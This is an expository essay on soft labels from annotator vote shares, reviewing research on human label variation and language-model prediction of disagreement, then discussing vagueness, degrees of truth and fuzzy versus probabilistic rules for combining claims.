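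In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal then collected enough votes to measure the shares closely. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 judgements for each of 4,645 items. For 3,113 items, people chose between "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". For the other 1,532, they chose the better of two hypotheses about a pair of observations. People disagreed sharply on many items, and the best models of the time could not reproduce how their votes split.

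The usual name for the phenomenon, human label variation, comes from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). She avoids "disagreement" because the word implies that the differing views cannot all be right. In one of her examples, one person asks whether everything is OK and the other answers that they are just mad at their agent. One annotator could reasonably take this as a yes and another as a no. The term covers plausible differences like this one but not errors, such as slips of attention. Plank reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data.

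The term "human label variation" describes a pattern in the labels without specifying its cause. Plank lists ambiguous items, genuine differences of opinion and unsure annotators among the causes, so ten people guessing at an unfamiliar slang word could produce it too. A raw vote share also includes the slips that her definition excludes, unless somebody has removed them.

### Training on the shares

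Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, compared 14 training methods on six datasets covering subjects from hate speech to sentence inference and legal problems. They fine-tuned small language models of about 100 million parameters and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Two of the simplest methods did best. One trains on the annotator shares as soft labels, and the other, repeated labelling, keeps each annotator's answer as a separate example with a hard label. Each method beat training on the voted label in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Eight of the ten exceptions for soft labels were on measures that compare the model's top answer with the voted label, so a developer who needs only that answer has less reason to collect shares.

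In theory, both methods have the same best output, the average label, but repeated labelling worked better for Llama on ChaosNLI and on a hate-speech dataset. Training for longer on the soft labels did not eliminate the difference. Repeated labelling also made the ChaosNLI training set 100 times as large. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that a large model benefits from training on one answer at a time, but they did not test this explanation.

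Singh and colleagues make the stronger claim that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target and not an estimate of something else. To support this, they trained a small classifier on the output of an unchanged pretrained model, once with shares and once with voted labels. They used a selection of CIFAR-10H photographs, many of them contested, a set of texts each rated for politeness by about seven people, and ChaosNLI. Training on shares reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution on all three. They report an average reduction of 32%, but their figures for the individual datasets are 32% for the photographs, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for politeness, which average 20%. Accuracy against the voted label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and did not change detectably on the other two.

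These experiments show that models can learn the shares without losing accuracy. This does not make the shares the correct target, because a model trained on shares should match them more closely than a model trained on something else. The argument for using them as the target has to be based on the question the annotators were answering.

### How many annotators are enough

Annotator shares may help only because they are soft. If so, label smoothing, which softens every label without extra annotation, might work as well. Kohli (2026) tested this on ChaosNLI in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* by fine-tuning a small model on 2,179 items with voted labels, with smoothed labels at five strengths, and with the shares of all 100 annotators.

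Smoothing gave the model part of the benefit of training on shares. The divergence from the human distribution was 0.226 with voted labels, 0.175 with the best smoothing and 0.136 with shares. Kohli also measured the correlation between how spread out the model's outputs were on an item and how much the item divided people. It was 0.64 with shares, 0.49 with voted labels and between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing. A model cannot learn which items are contested from labels that are all equally soft. On the most contested third of the items, the heaviest smoothing came slightly closer to the votes than training on shares did, but on the clearest third its divergence was more than twice that of training on shares.

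Kohli then repeated the training with fewer annotators per item. The table gives the improvement over voted labels for each number of annotators, as a percentage of the improvement with 100 annotators.

| Annotators per item | Matching the human distribution | Identifying contested items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The match levels off near 10 annotators, while identifying the contested items takes 20 to 50. A few votes are usually enough to identify the more popular answer, but not to measure how divided people are. Suppose 70% of people would answer "yes" to an item. Three annotators will all give the same answer 37% of the time, making the item look uncontested, while ten will do so less than 3% of the time.

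The same pattern appeared in 990 chatbot conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. Using three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in the match but 62% of the improvement in identifying contested items. The exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks, and they probably slightly overstate how well a few annotators work, because Kohli always used all 100 annotators' votes to decide when to stop training. The experiment also kept the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show whether a developer who can afford 10,000 votes should buy ten for each of 1,000 items or one for each of 10,000.

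Kohli also trained the model on the votes of 80 annotators and tested it against the other 20. The correlation was 0.58 when the training labels were vote shares and at most 0.42 when they were smoothed labels. The model had thus learned something about how people in this pool divide, beyond how those 80 voted.

### Predicting one annotator at a time

The share of annotators who chose a label doesn't show which annotators chose it. The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competition tested whether models can also predict each annotator's choice. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions for some or all of four datasets.

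| Dataset | Items | What annotators judged | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | 7,036 | How sarcastic a response is, from 1 to 6 | 872 |
| MultiPICo | 18,778 | Whether an online reply is ironic, in nine languages | 506 |
| Paraphrase Detection | 500 | How far two questions are paraphrases, from −5 to 5 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | 500 | Whether one sentence follows from another, with several labels allowed | 4 |

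In Task A, the teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item. In Task B, which the organizers call "perspectivist", they predicted the label that each annotator gave. Task B keeps information that averaging the labels would lose. For example, four annotators compared the questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" and gave ratings of −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average of 1.25 doesn't show that two ratings were negative and two were positive.

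In two of the datasets, annotators rate degree. A soft label for sarcasm is then the share of annotators who chose 1, the share who chose 2, and so on. Someone who believes that sarcasm comes in degrees can therefore still use these shares to record how people differ about the degree.

The system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) won both tasks. Sorensen and Choi took a language model with 12 billion parameters and trained it on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary, then on the competition's own data. To predict how an annotator would rate a new item, they filled the model's prompt with that person's earlier ratings, between 16 and 35 on average. For Task A, they averaged the predictions for each annotator to make the soft label. All three top teams made their soft labels this way.

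The earlier ratings mattered most. When Sorensen and Choi cut them to a single example, the average error on paraphrases rose from 0.119 to 0.216 (as a fraction of the scale), and the error rate on irony rose from 28.9% to 30.5%. Removing the annotators' age, gender and other personal details made little difference. If people's labels differed only because of careless slips, their earlier ratings would not help predict the next one. On the rating scales, though, some of the benefit may come from learning an annotator's habits, such as favoring the ends of the scale.

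Individual answers remained hard to predict. Always predicting the most frequent label gave an error rate of 31.6% on irony, less than three points worse than the winner's, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline. The overall winner did not come first on the two datasets with four annotators, where a much smaller model that combined each text with information about the annotator made the fewest errors.

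### Can language models predict the split?

The LeWiDi winner learned from many human labels for the same task. A developer would save a lot of money if a general-purpose language model could predict the shares without those labels. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), recent studies have found that labels from language models only partly reproduce human disagreement, and that the result depends on the model.

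Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. They compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length about problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On items that divided the annotators, the R1 models beat their chat counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the chat models to think step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was not the obstacle. In a sample of outputs that the researchers read, the R1 model's responses usually treated the annotation guidelines as something everybody would apply in the same way, while the chat model's responses took people's different backgrounds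 into account.

None of these models did well on the contested items. Ni and colleagues had selected items on which at least a third of the annotators were in the minority, so a program that always answered 0.5 would have missed the share by at most 0.17. On average, the R1 models missed it by 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and the prompt, and the chat models that reasoned step by step missed it by 0.19 to 0.28. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models were not told the items were contested. But it shows that they often predicted a clear majority where there was none.

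In 98% of comparisons on the contested items, asking a model what proportion of annotators would say "yes" worked better than sampling ten answers and counting how many were "yes". Ten samples mainly show how much the model's own answer varies, and a model can answer consistently even when its estimate is that people are divided.

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) gave seven open reasoning models ChaosNLI items as multiple-choice questions and compared the models' answer probabilities with the human votes. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the votes for nearly every model, even in some cases where the top answer became less accurate. They then gave each model reasoning that another had written. On one part of ChaosNLI, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation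 in distance from the human distribution. Most of the remaining variation in distance depended on which model read the text. The reasoning therefore largely determined the top answer, while the model reading it largely determined how much probability the other answers received. The models were not asked to estimate the votes, so the result concerns their own answers more than their knowledge of how people answer.

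Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, had a reasoning model predict each distribution in the LeWiDi data ten times and a second model grade the steps of its reasoning. Choosing the prediction with the best-graded reasoning, a method that works well in mathematics, was no better overall than taking a single prediction. Averaging all ten was better on every dataset. The ten often included a good prediction, but the grades did not identify it. Always picking the prediction closest to the actual distribution would have roughly halved the error on sarcasm.

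Larger models are not reliably better at predicting these shares. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that larger language models were more confident than smaller ones and further from the human labels. Ni and colleagues found that predictions usually improved with size, though less so on contested items. Human labels for the task helped more than size did. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, small models fine-tuned on thousands of human labels beat the best prompted models on all the emotion datasets. Sorensen and Choi's model, given annotators' earlier ratings but not the extra training, predicted the shares for irony barely better than a constant guess.

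### A share of whom, and in answer to what?

An annotator share describes a particular group. Suppose that 90% of older readers and 50% of younger readers find a reply rude. A pool with equal numbers of each gives the label 0.7, while a pool with one older reader for every four younger ones gives 0.58. Both labels are correct for their pools, but if a developer's users resemble the second pool, a model trained on labels from the first will overestimate how many of them find such a reply rude.

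Most of the evidence above comes from narrow pools of annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recruited online workers in five English-speaking countries and removed 14 whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with the others'. This is a sensible way to catch careless workers, but it can also remove people who consistently see things differently. Kohli's 20 held-out annotators came from the same pool as the other 80. Every annotator in the LeWiDi test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure whether the systems could predict how new annotators would label.

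A label's share depends on the instructions as well as the annotators. Suppose that ten annotators all think that both "entailment" and "neutral" are defensible for a pair of sentences. If they must choose one label, as in ChaosNLI, they may divide evenly and give each label a share of 0.5. If they are allowed to choose several, as in VariErr NLI, the same opinions can give both labels a share of 1.

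How much a vote counts can also depend on how the task is defined. In formal logic, one sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is, so a valid proof outweighs even a hundred votes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski quote the looser definition that language researchers use, on which entailment holds if a human reader would typically infer that the second sentence is most likely true. Votes from many people are then direct evidence of the right answer, because the question is about what people infer.

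### Seven votes out of ten

Even with a fixed population and a fixed question, ten votes measure the share poorly. If the annotators are a random sample, the standard error of an observed share of 0.7 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{10}}\approx 0.14.$$

If seven of ten annotators choose a label, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for the share of the whole population that would choose it is 0.40 to 0.89. Ten annotators drawn from an evenly divided population will split seven to three, or more unevenly, 34% of the time. With 70 votes out of 100, as in ChaosNLI, the interval is 0.60 to 0.78. Estimating the share to within five percentage points takes about 320 annotators.

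Sampling error also limits how well a system can score in a competition. Each irony item in LeWiDi has about five annotators. If 70% of people would call a reply ironic, a system that correctly predicts 0.7 will miss the observed share of five random annotators by 0.17 on average. The winner missed by 0.21, compared with 0.26 for a constant guess, so much of its error may come from the small number of votes.

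The error affects training less than these figures suggest. A random sample gives the right share on average, and a model that learns from many similar items averages out much of the error. That is why three annotators per item could achieve 81% of the improvement in Kohli's experiment. Adding a fraction of an imaginary vote to every class also helps, because it keeps a few votes from producing a share of exactly 0 or 1. With ten annotators and a third of a vote added to each of the three classes, the model matched the human distribution almost as well as with 100 annotators, but it was still worse at identifying the contested items.

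### When most people are wrong

Suppose seven of ten annotators guess that an unfamiliar slang word is an insult, but a dictionary defines it as a friendly greeting. The annotator share is still 0.7. A model that outputs 0.7 may predict well how often other annotators will call the word an insult, but as a credence that it is one, 0.7 is badly misleading to anyone who could have looked it up. Collecting 1,000 more votes from the same pool would only give a more precise estimate of how many annotators misunderstand the word.

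Expertise reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In one dataset that Kurniawan and colleagues used, practising lawyers read requests for legal help and selected the relevant areas of law from a list of 33. About five or six lawyers read each request, and they often chose differently because they had different specialisms and experience. Kurniawan and colleagues treat all of these answers as valid, since interpreting the law is a lawyer's job. That is reasonable for many requests. But if one lawyer in five notices a tenancy claim that the other four overlooked, the share of 0.2 reflects how easy the claim is to miss and is weak evidence of whether it would succeed in court.

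Whether such a label is a defect depends on what the developer wants to know. A filter that hides replies with a score above 0.5 will hide the friendly greeting. The share is the right number if the filter is meant to spare readers from feeling insulted, because most of them would misread the word and feel insulted. But a filter meant to identify and punish people who insult others will wrongly punish the person who wrote the greeting.

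## Reading the label as a degree of truth

The ten readers of the borderline reply agree that it is curt and somewhat rude, and they have no more facts to look up, so its label of 0.7 reflects neither ignorance nor disagreement. A degree theorist would say that the claim "this reply is rude" is 0.7 true. Whether that makes sense depends on what vagueness is, which philosophers still dispute.

### Borderline cases and the heap

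Many ordinary words are vague. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a man who is 180 cm tall is a borderline case of "tall", and an elevator is a borderline case of "vehicle". People disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and the same person may answer differently on another occasion.

A speaker can remove an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but Black (1937) argued in *Vagueness* that trying to remove vagueness changes the claim. His example is "The hall was half full". If we replace it with "The ratio of people to seats was exactly half", one extra person makes the new sentence false but not the old one. Guidelines for annotators have the same problem. If a company defines a rude reply as one that contains a word from a fixed list, anyone can check the hard labels, but the labels no longer record which replies are rude.

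Vague terms also produce the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying the second claim 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), any such argument needs a series of cases in which neighbors barely differ and a word that is true of the first case and false of the last.

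One can build a similar series for "rude" by softening an abusive reply slightly, a thousand times, until it is courteous. If no single change turns a rude reply into one that isn't rude, then the courteous reply is also rude. Anyone who gives every reply in the series a hard label has to switch from 1 (rude) to 0 (not rude) between two replies that readers can hardly tell apart.

### What 0.7 means on three accounts

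Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory among the most popular responses to the paradox. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, possible thresholds for "tall" follow a bell curve centered on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Someone 182.6 cm tall is above 70% of these thresholds, so the claim "this person is tall" has a value of 0.7. The three theories differ on what the thresholds are.

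Epistemicists believe that only one threshold for "tall" is correct. The 0.7 is then a credence that the threshold lies below 182.6 cm. Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, argues that people's use of "tall" fixes the boundary, but that nobody can know all of that use or how it determines the boundary. He also argues that we can know that something is tall only if things very slightly shorter are tall too. This condition fails close to the boundary, so a correct answer there is luck rather than knowledge. Even supporters admit that the theory is hard to believe.

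Supervaluationists think that usage doesn't settle where a vague word's boundary lies, and that there are many admissible ways of drawing it. A claim is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. The standard theory has no degrees of truth such as 0.7, and neither hard label is correct for a borderline reply. A developer could get a number by weighting each admissible boundary and adding up the weights of those on which the claim is true, but somebody would have to choose the weights. Oddly, the theory also counts "There is a height at which people start to be tall" as true, because every admissible boundary supplies such a height, even though this is true of no particular height. Supervaluationists reply that "tall" would have a sharp boundary only if some particular height were the boundary.

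Degree theorists think truth comes in degrees. If John is balder than Jo, then "John is bald" is truer than "Jo is bald". On this view, if a sentence is true to degree 0.7, its correct label is 0.7, and a hard label of 1 is off by 0.3.

Degrees also explain why the sorites argument is so convincing. Take a line of 1,001 people, each slightly shorter than the last, and let the degree to which each is tall fall from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.001. In a logic that Jan Łukasiewicz developed, "if A then B" has the value

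$$\min(1,\;1-x+y),$$

where x is the degree of A and y the degree of B. "If this person is tall, so is the next" then has a value of 0.999 all the way down the line. Every premise is almost completely true, but each inference can lose 0.001, and after a thousand inferences nothing is left. The conclusion that the last person is tall has a value of 0.

### Rules for "not", "and" and "or"

Many degree theorists calculate the value of a compound claim from the values of its parts. The most common rules come from Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets, which are sets that things can belong to partially, in 1965. If A has the value x and B has the value y, then

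$$\text{not }A = 1-x,\qquad A\text{ and }B=\min(x,y),\qquad A\text{ or }B=\max(x,y).$$

A reply that is rude to degree 0.7 and sarcastic to degree 0.4 is therefore "rude and sarcastic" to degree 0.4 and "rude or sarcastic" to degree 0.7. The table compares these rules with those of probability for a reply labelled 0.5 for rudeness.

| Claim | Degree of truth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not rude | 0.5 | 0.5 |
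| Rude and rude | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rude and not rude | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rude or not rude | 0.5 | 1 |

The choice of the minimum may look arbitrary, but it follows from three modest assumptions. Combining A with something completely true leaves the value of A unchanged. Making one part truer never makes the whole less true. And "A and A" is exactly as true as A. Lawry (2006), in *Vague Concepts and Fuzzy Sets*, gives the short proof. Write f for the rule and suppose that x is the smaller value. Then

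$$x=f(x,x)\le f(x,y)\le f(x,1)=x,$$

so f(x, y) has to be x. A similar argument shows that the rule for "or" has to be the maximum.

### Why credences do not combine this way

When someone tosses a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" each have a credence of 0.5. "Heads and tails" has a credence of 0, while "heads and heads" has a credence of 0.5. Both compounds join two claims with a credence of 0.5, so the credence of a compound can't be calculated from the credences of its parts alone. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy Logic and Probability*, call this the main difference between degrees of belief and degrees of truth.

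The difference arises because a credence summarizes many possible situations. If I have a credence of 0.7 that a slang word is an insult and 0.4 that its writer was angry, my credence that both are true could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, depending on how often the two go together. A degree of truth describes a single situation in which all the facts are already fixed. We don't need to know how possibilities overlap, so a rule that uses only the two degrees can at least make sense.

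Applying the degree rules to credences can give wrong answers. *A Crash Course on Generalized Possibilistic Logic* (Dubois and Prade, 2018) discusses a logic with three values, 0, ½ and 1, in which people often use ½ to mean "unknown". The logic uses the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and 1 − x for "not", so if we don't know whether a word is an insult, the claim that it both is and isn't one also comes out as unknown. But we know that this claim is false, however little we know about the word.

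In 1993 the computer scientist Charles Elkan argued that fuzzy logic collapses into ordinary two-valued logic. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, replied that he had relied on an equivalence that holds in ordinary logic but need not hold for vague claims. They also showed, however, that when claims are simply true or false, no set of rules can always calculate the credence in a compound claim from the credences in its parts.

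Lawry's version of their theorem takes only a few lines. Suppose that we want to compute all compounds from their parts, that "A or A" should have the same value as A, and that "A or not A" should always have the value 1. The second requirement forces the rule for "or" to be the maximum. With 1 − x for "not", the third then becomes

$$\max(x,1-x)=1,$$

which is true only when x is 0 or 1. Every value in between has disappeared. A credence has to satisfy both requirements, because "heads or heads" is the same event as "heads" and because the coin is certain to land heads or not. Credences between 0 and 1 are therefore possible only if we give up computing them from the parts. Degree theorists can keep the computation if they give up one of the requirements.

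### Can a contradiction be half true?

Degree theorists who use Zadeh's rules have to accept that "rude or not rude" is not always completely true and that "rude and not rude" can be half true. Critics regard the second result as a reason to reject the theory, because they think a contradiction is false whatever the facts are.

One response is that this result is correct for borderline cases. If someone asks whether a curt reply was rude, "it was and it wasn't" is a natural answer. Dubois, Esteva and colleagues likewise say in *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization* that something can have both a gradual property and its opposite to some extent at once.

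Robin Giles used bets to explain how the minimum rule could apply here. In his system, anyone who asserts a claim has to pay one unit if it is false, and the claim's value is 1 minus the risk of paying. Someone who asserts "A and B" lets an opponent choose which of the two they must stand by. The opponent chooses the riskier one, so the compound has the lower of the two values. Lawry objects that an opponent who knows whether A is true will always win against "A and not A". This is a good objection to using the minimum for the slang word, since the opponent could look the word up. It is weaker for the curt reply, because there may be no yes-or-no answer for the opponent to know, although it is then also unclear who could settle the bet.

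Other degree theorists change the rule for "and". Hájek and colleagues use a logic that has a second "and" alongside the minimum, with the value

$$\max(0,\;x+y-1).$$

Under this rule, "rude and not rude" is always true to degree 0. The drawback is that repeating a claim makes it less true, so a reply that is rude to degree 0.7 is "rude and rude" only to degree 0.4. By Dubois and Prade's theorem, any set of rules that removes half-true contradictions in this way has some drawback of this kind.

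Dorothy Edgington avoids the choice by denying that the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. Her theory has degrees but keeps classical logic, and Igor Douven and Lieven Decock have suggested that her degrees have the structure of probabilities. Her theory limits what we can learn from how labels combine. If people gave "rude and not rude" a value of 0.5, that would count against reading their numbers as coherent credences, but if they gave it 0, the numbers could be either credences or Edgington's degrees of truth.

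### Votes as degrees of truth

Degrees of truth would be easier to measure if they reflected how often speakers apply a word to an object. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested in 1907 that speakers apply a word like "heap" at different points, and proposed a smooth curve in place of a sharp boundary. Black developed a similar idea in 1937. He measured how consistently speakers apply a word L to an object x, and called the result C(L, x). When the objects form a series, for example from clearly tall to clearly short, these numbers form a curve that Black called a consistency profile. He added that someone who defines probability as a long-run frequency could interpret C(L, x) as the probability that the word applies. Dubois and colleagues see these profiles as a forerunner of fuzzy sets.

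A consistency profile depends partly on the examples people judge. In one of Black's experiments, people agreed beforehand to divide a series at a single point, and he remarked that a longer series would have avoided any tendency to choose the middle. Similarly, annotators who have just read fifty abusive replies may be less likely to call a curt one rude.

In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Halpern (2018) suggests that a claim's degree of truth can be the fraction of agents for whom it is true. He expects this fraction to be near 0 or 1 for most claims, because people could not communicate if they seldom agreed on what words apply to.

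Halpern's fraction counts the people who would accept a claim if they knew all the objective facts, so it can differ from the share of annotators who accept it. People may disagree about whether a stadium holds 20,000 spectators because they are bad at estimating crowds, but with an exact count they would all give the same answer, so the claim has a degree of 0 or 1. The same applies to the slang word once everyone has read the dictionary. A vote of seven to three can therefore measure a degree of truth in Halpern's sense only if the annotators already know all the relevant facts and still apply the word differently.

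His proposal supports the rule for "not". If seven of ten informed annotators call a reply rude and the other three say it is not, "the reply is rude" is true to degree 0.7 and "the reply is not rude" is true to degree 0.3, and the two degrees add up to 1.

Treating the share of people who apply a word as its degree of truth does not support the minimum rule for "and", as Halpern himself points out. That rule gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees. Suppose seven of ten people call a reply rude and six call it sarcastic. At least three people must have said both, because seven and six total three more than ten, and at most six can have said both. The degree of "rude and sarcastic" can therefore be 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. The minimum rule gives 0.6, which is correct only if everyone who found the reply sarcastic also found it rude. The rule also gives 0.3 for "rude and not rude", although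 none of the ten said both.

A developer who has stored only the two shares cannot work out the share for the compound claim. Dubois and colleagues mention two ways to combine several people's views: working out each person's answer to the compound claim and then averaging, or averaging first and then combining the averages. They prefer the first because it respects what each person said, but the developer can use it only with the individual votes.

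The minimum rule works for one kind of voter. Lawry quotes a suggestion by Brian Gaines that people may judge a question by the same evidence but require different amounts of it before they say yes. The most lenient person then says yes whenever anyone else does. If a reply shows stronger signs of rudeness than of sarcasm, everyone who says "sarcastic" will also say "rude", so the share who say both equals the share who say "sarcastic", which is the smaller of the two. Jimoh and colleagues' annotators of sarcasm in Yorùbá seem to be voters of this kind, because they noticed the same signs but had different standards.

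To make the rule work for "rude and not rude" as well, Lawry has to make a stranger assumption, that people who are easily persuaded of one description are easily persuaded of its opposite. Suppose ten annotators are ranked from most lenient to strictest and paired from the two ends, so that the most lenient is paired with the strictest. An annotator accepts "not rude" exactly when their partner refuses to say "rude". If the seven most lenient call a reply rude and the three strictest do not, the three most lenient accept both descriptions, because their partners are the three strictest. Three in ten therefore accept both, and the minimum rule gives the correct answer of 0.3. Most datasets would not show this behavior even if it exists, because annotators who have to choose between "rude" and "not rude" cannot choose both.

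Votes and degrees can also differ in a simple case. If all ten annotators find the curt reply a little more rude than not, and have to answer yes or no, they may all answer yes. The annotator share is then 1, although nobody thinks the reply is completely rude. Halpern assumes that each person, given the facts, is ready to say yes or no to every claim, so his degrees come from differences between people and leave out the degrees that one person may have in mind.

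### Seven true parts out of ten

"Partly true" is also commonly used for an answer that mixes true and false statements, even if none of them is vague. Suppose a chatbot makes ten statements about a city and seven are correct. People would call the answer partly true, and a grader might give it 0.7, the proportion of statements that are true. But each statement is definitely true or definitely false, and the claim that all ten are true is false. The minimum rule gives that claim a 0, because the three false statements each have a value of 0. Rubric scores, which come from checking an answer against a list of requirements, are often proportions of this kind.

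If three of an answer's ten statements are false, a fact-checker can identify the three that a better answer would replace, but a curt reply has no separate 30% that isn't rude. The proportion also depends on how the grader divides the answer. If the grader splits one false sentence into three false statements, seven of twelve statements are true and the score falls from 0.7 to 0.58. A claim can also be strictly false but close to the truth, such as saying that 100 people came to a meeting when 98 did. Dubois and colleagues mention theories that treat this closeness as a distance from the truth, which, like the proportion of true statements, doesn't require borderline cases.

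The two meanings are harder to separate when a vague word depends on several features. A reply may be rude because of features such as name-calling, sarcasm or a refusal to answer the question. An annotator could check for ten such features and find seven. The 0.7 is then a proportion, and each feature could be definitely present or absent. But no rule of English settles how many features a rude reply needs or how much each one counts, so the claim that the reply is rude can still be borderline after all ten checks, and it need not be true to degree 0.7.

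### Is 0.7 too precise?

If the claim that a reply is rude is true to degree 0.7, it is not true to degree 0.69 or 0.71. Critics ask what could make one of these numbers correct and the others wrong. Halpern notes that "true to degree 0.3" is a precise statement even when the original claim is vague, and doubts that replacing one vague claim with a continuum of precise ones solves the problem of vagueness.

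Dubois and colleagues respond that the numbers only represent an order. On their view, giving one reply a degree of 0.7 and another 0.6 means that the first is ruder, and the exact values are a convenience that depends on the context. Dominic Hyde also uses infinitely many values as a formal device, without believing in degrees of truth.

This is a reasonable defense of fuzzy logic, but it causes a problem for soft labels. If only the order matters, we could replace every label with its square, because squaring keeps numbers between 0 and 1 in the same order. The minimum rule would still pick out the same claim. But suppose two annotators rate a reply at 0.2 and 0.8. A model trained on both ratings with squared error or cross-entropy learns their average, 0.5. If we square the ratings first, the model learns the average of 0.04 and 0.64, which is 0.34, or 0.58 when converted back to the original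 scale. The distances between labels therefore matter as well as their order.

Some points on the scale are less arbitrary than others. 0 and 1 stand for clear cases, and if the negation of a claim with truth value x has the value 1 − x, then a claim at 0.5 is as true as its negation. An annotator can therefore meaningfully report that a reply is somewhat more rude than not, but someone still has to decide what distinguishes a 0.7 from a 0.6.

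One proposal measures the degree of truth by similarity to a clear example, so a reply is rude to the degree that it is similar to the nearest clearly rude reply. Lawry thinks this only moves the difficulty to measuring similarity. Similarity in height is easy to measure, but he can find no simple measure of how similar a plant is to a typical tree. Degrees of this kind also don't always follow the minimum rule. A guppy is not a typical pet or a typical fish, but it is a very typical pet fish, so the compound has a higher value than either of its parts.

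Degrees of truth may not form a complete order. Two reddish patches can differ in hue, brightness and saturation so that neither is redder than the other. Similarly, a sneering reply and a dismissive one may be rude in such different ways that neither is ruder, but numerical labels must either rank one above the other or treat them as equally rude. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that fuzzy sets turn a partial order into a complete one.

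The philosopher Nicholas Smith responds by combining degrees of truth with an idea from supervaluationism. On his view, a vague word has many acceptable interpretations and no single correct one. The sneering reply can then be ruder than the dismissive one on some interpretations and less rude on others. A label of 0.7 would be one acceptable value among several, so an annotator who gave 0.65 would not have made a mistake.

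### Borderline cases of being borderline

Another objection is that degrees don't remove sharp boundaries. In the series that runs from an abusive reply to a courteous one, some reply must be the last that is completely rude, or rude to degree 1. That reply seems just as hard to find as the last rude one. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that the term "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own. Black reports that Bertrand Russell assumed an endless series of doubtful regions, each with another doubtful region at its edge.

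The objection is strongest against theories with only three values, because they replace one sharp boundary with two. It also applies to supervaluationism if there is a sharp line between the admissible boundaries and the inadmissible ones. Rory Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, thinks that fuzzy logic may avoid sharp boundaries, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from clear that theories with infinitely many values do so. Smith argues that so-called higher-order vagueness is a separate phenomenon that needs its own answer.

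An annotator could give a soft label as a range, such as 0.3 to 0.7, instead of a single number. A range still has two exact endpoints, and it is difficult to combine with the rules for compounds. If "rude" has a range of 0.3 to 0.7, the rule 1 − x gives "not rude" the same range. Taking the minimum of the two ranges then gives 0.3 to 0.7 for "rude and not rude". The correct range is 0.3 to 0.5, because x and 1 − x cannot both be above 0.5.

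This is the same mistake as the one with the coin. The two ranges don't record that a high value for "rude" means a low value for "not rude". *Gradualness, uncertainty and bipolarity*, also by Dubois and Prade, similarly criticizes rules that compute with uncertain degrees as if they were degrees themselves. An annotator who can't decide between 0.6 and 0.8 has a credence about a degree of truth, and needs a way to use both. One is Smith's expected truth value, which averages the possible degrees, weighted by how likely each is.

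## Combining uncertainty and vagueness in one number

A person can be unsure of the facts and face a vague word at the same time. If someone is asked whether a man they have never met is tall, they may not know his height, and even if they learn it, he may turn out to be a borderline case. In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, Smith (2008) proposes a single account of belief that covers both uncertainty and vagueness, in which a person's degree of belief in a claim is its expected truth value.

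### Don's height

Suppose that Don is equally likely to be 186 cm or 180 cm tall, and that "Don is tall" is true to degree 0.9 at the greater height and 0.5 at the lesser. The expected truth value is

$$0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.5=0.7.$$

If the greater height has an 80% chance, the result rises to 0.82. The general formula for a claim S is

$$b(S)=\sum_w P(w)\,v_w(S),$$

where each w is a possible world, meaning a complete way things might be. P(w) is how likely the person thinks it is that w is the actual world, and v<sub>w</sub>(S) is the degree to which S is true in w. The calculation is older than Smith's theory. Milne (2009), in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, traces it to a 1968 article by Zadeh, who used it to define the probability of a fuzzy set.

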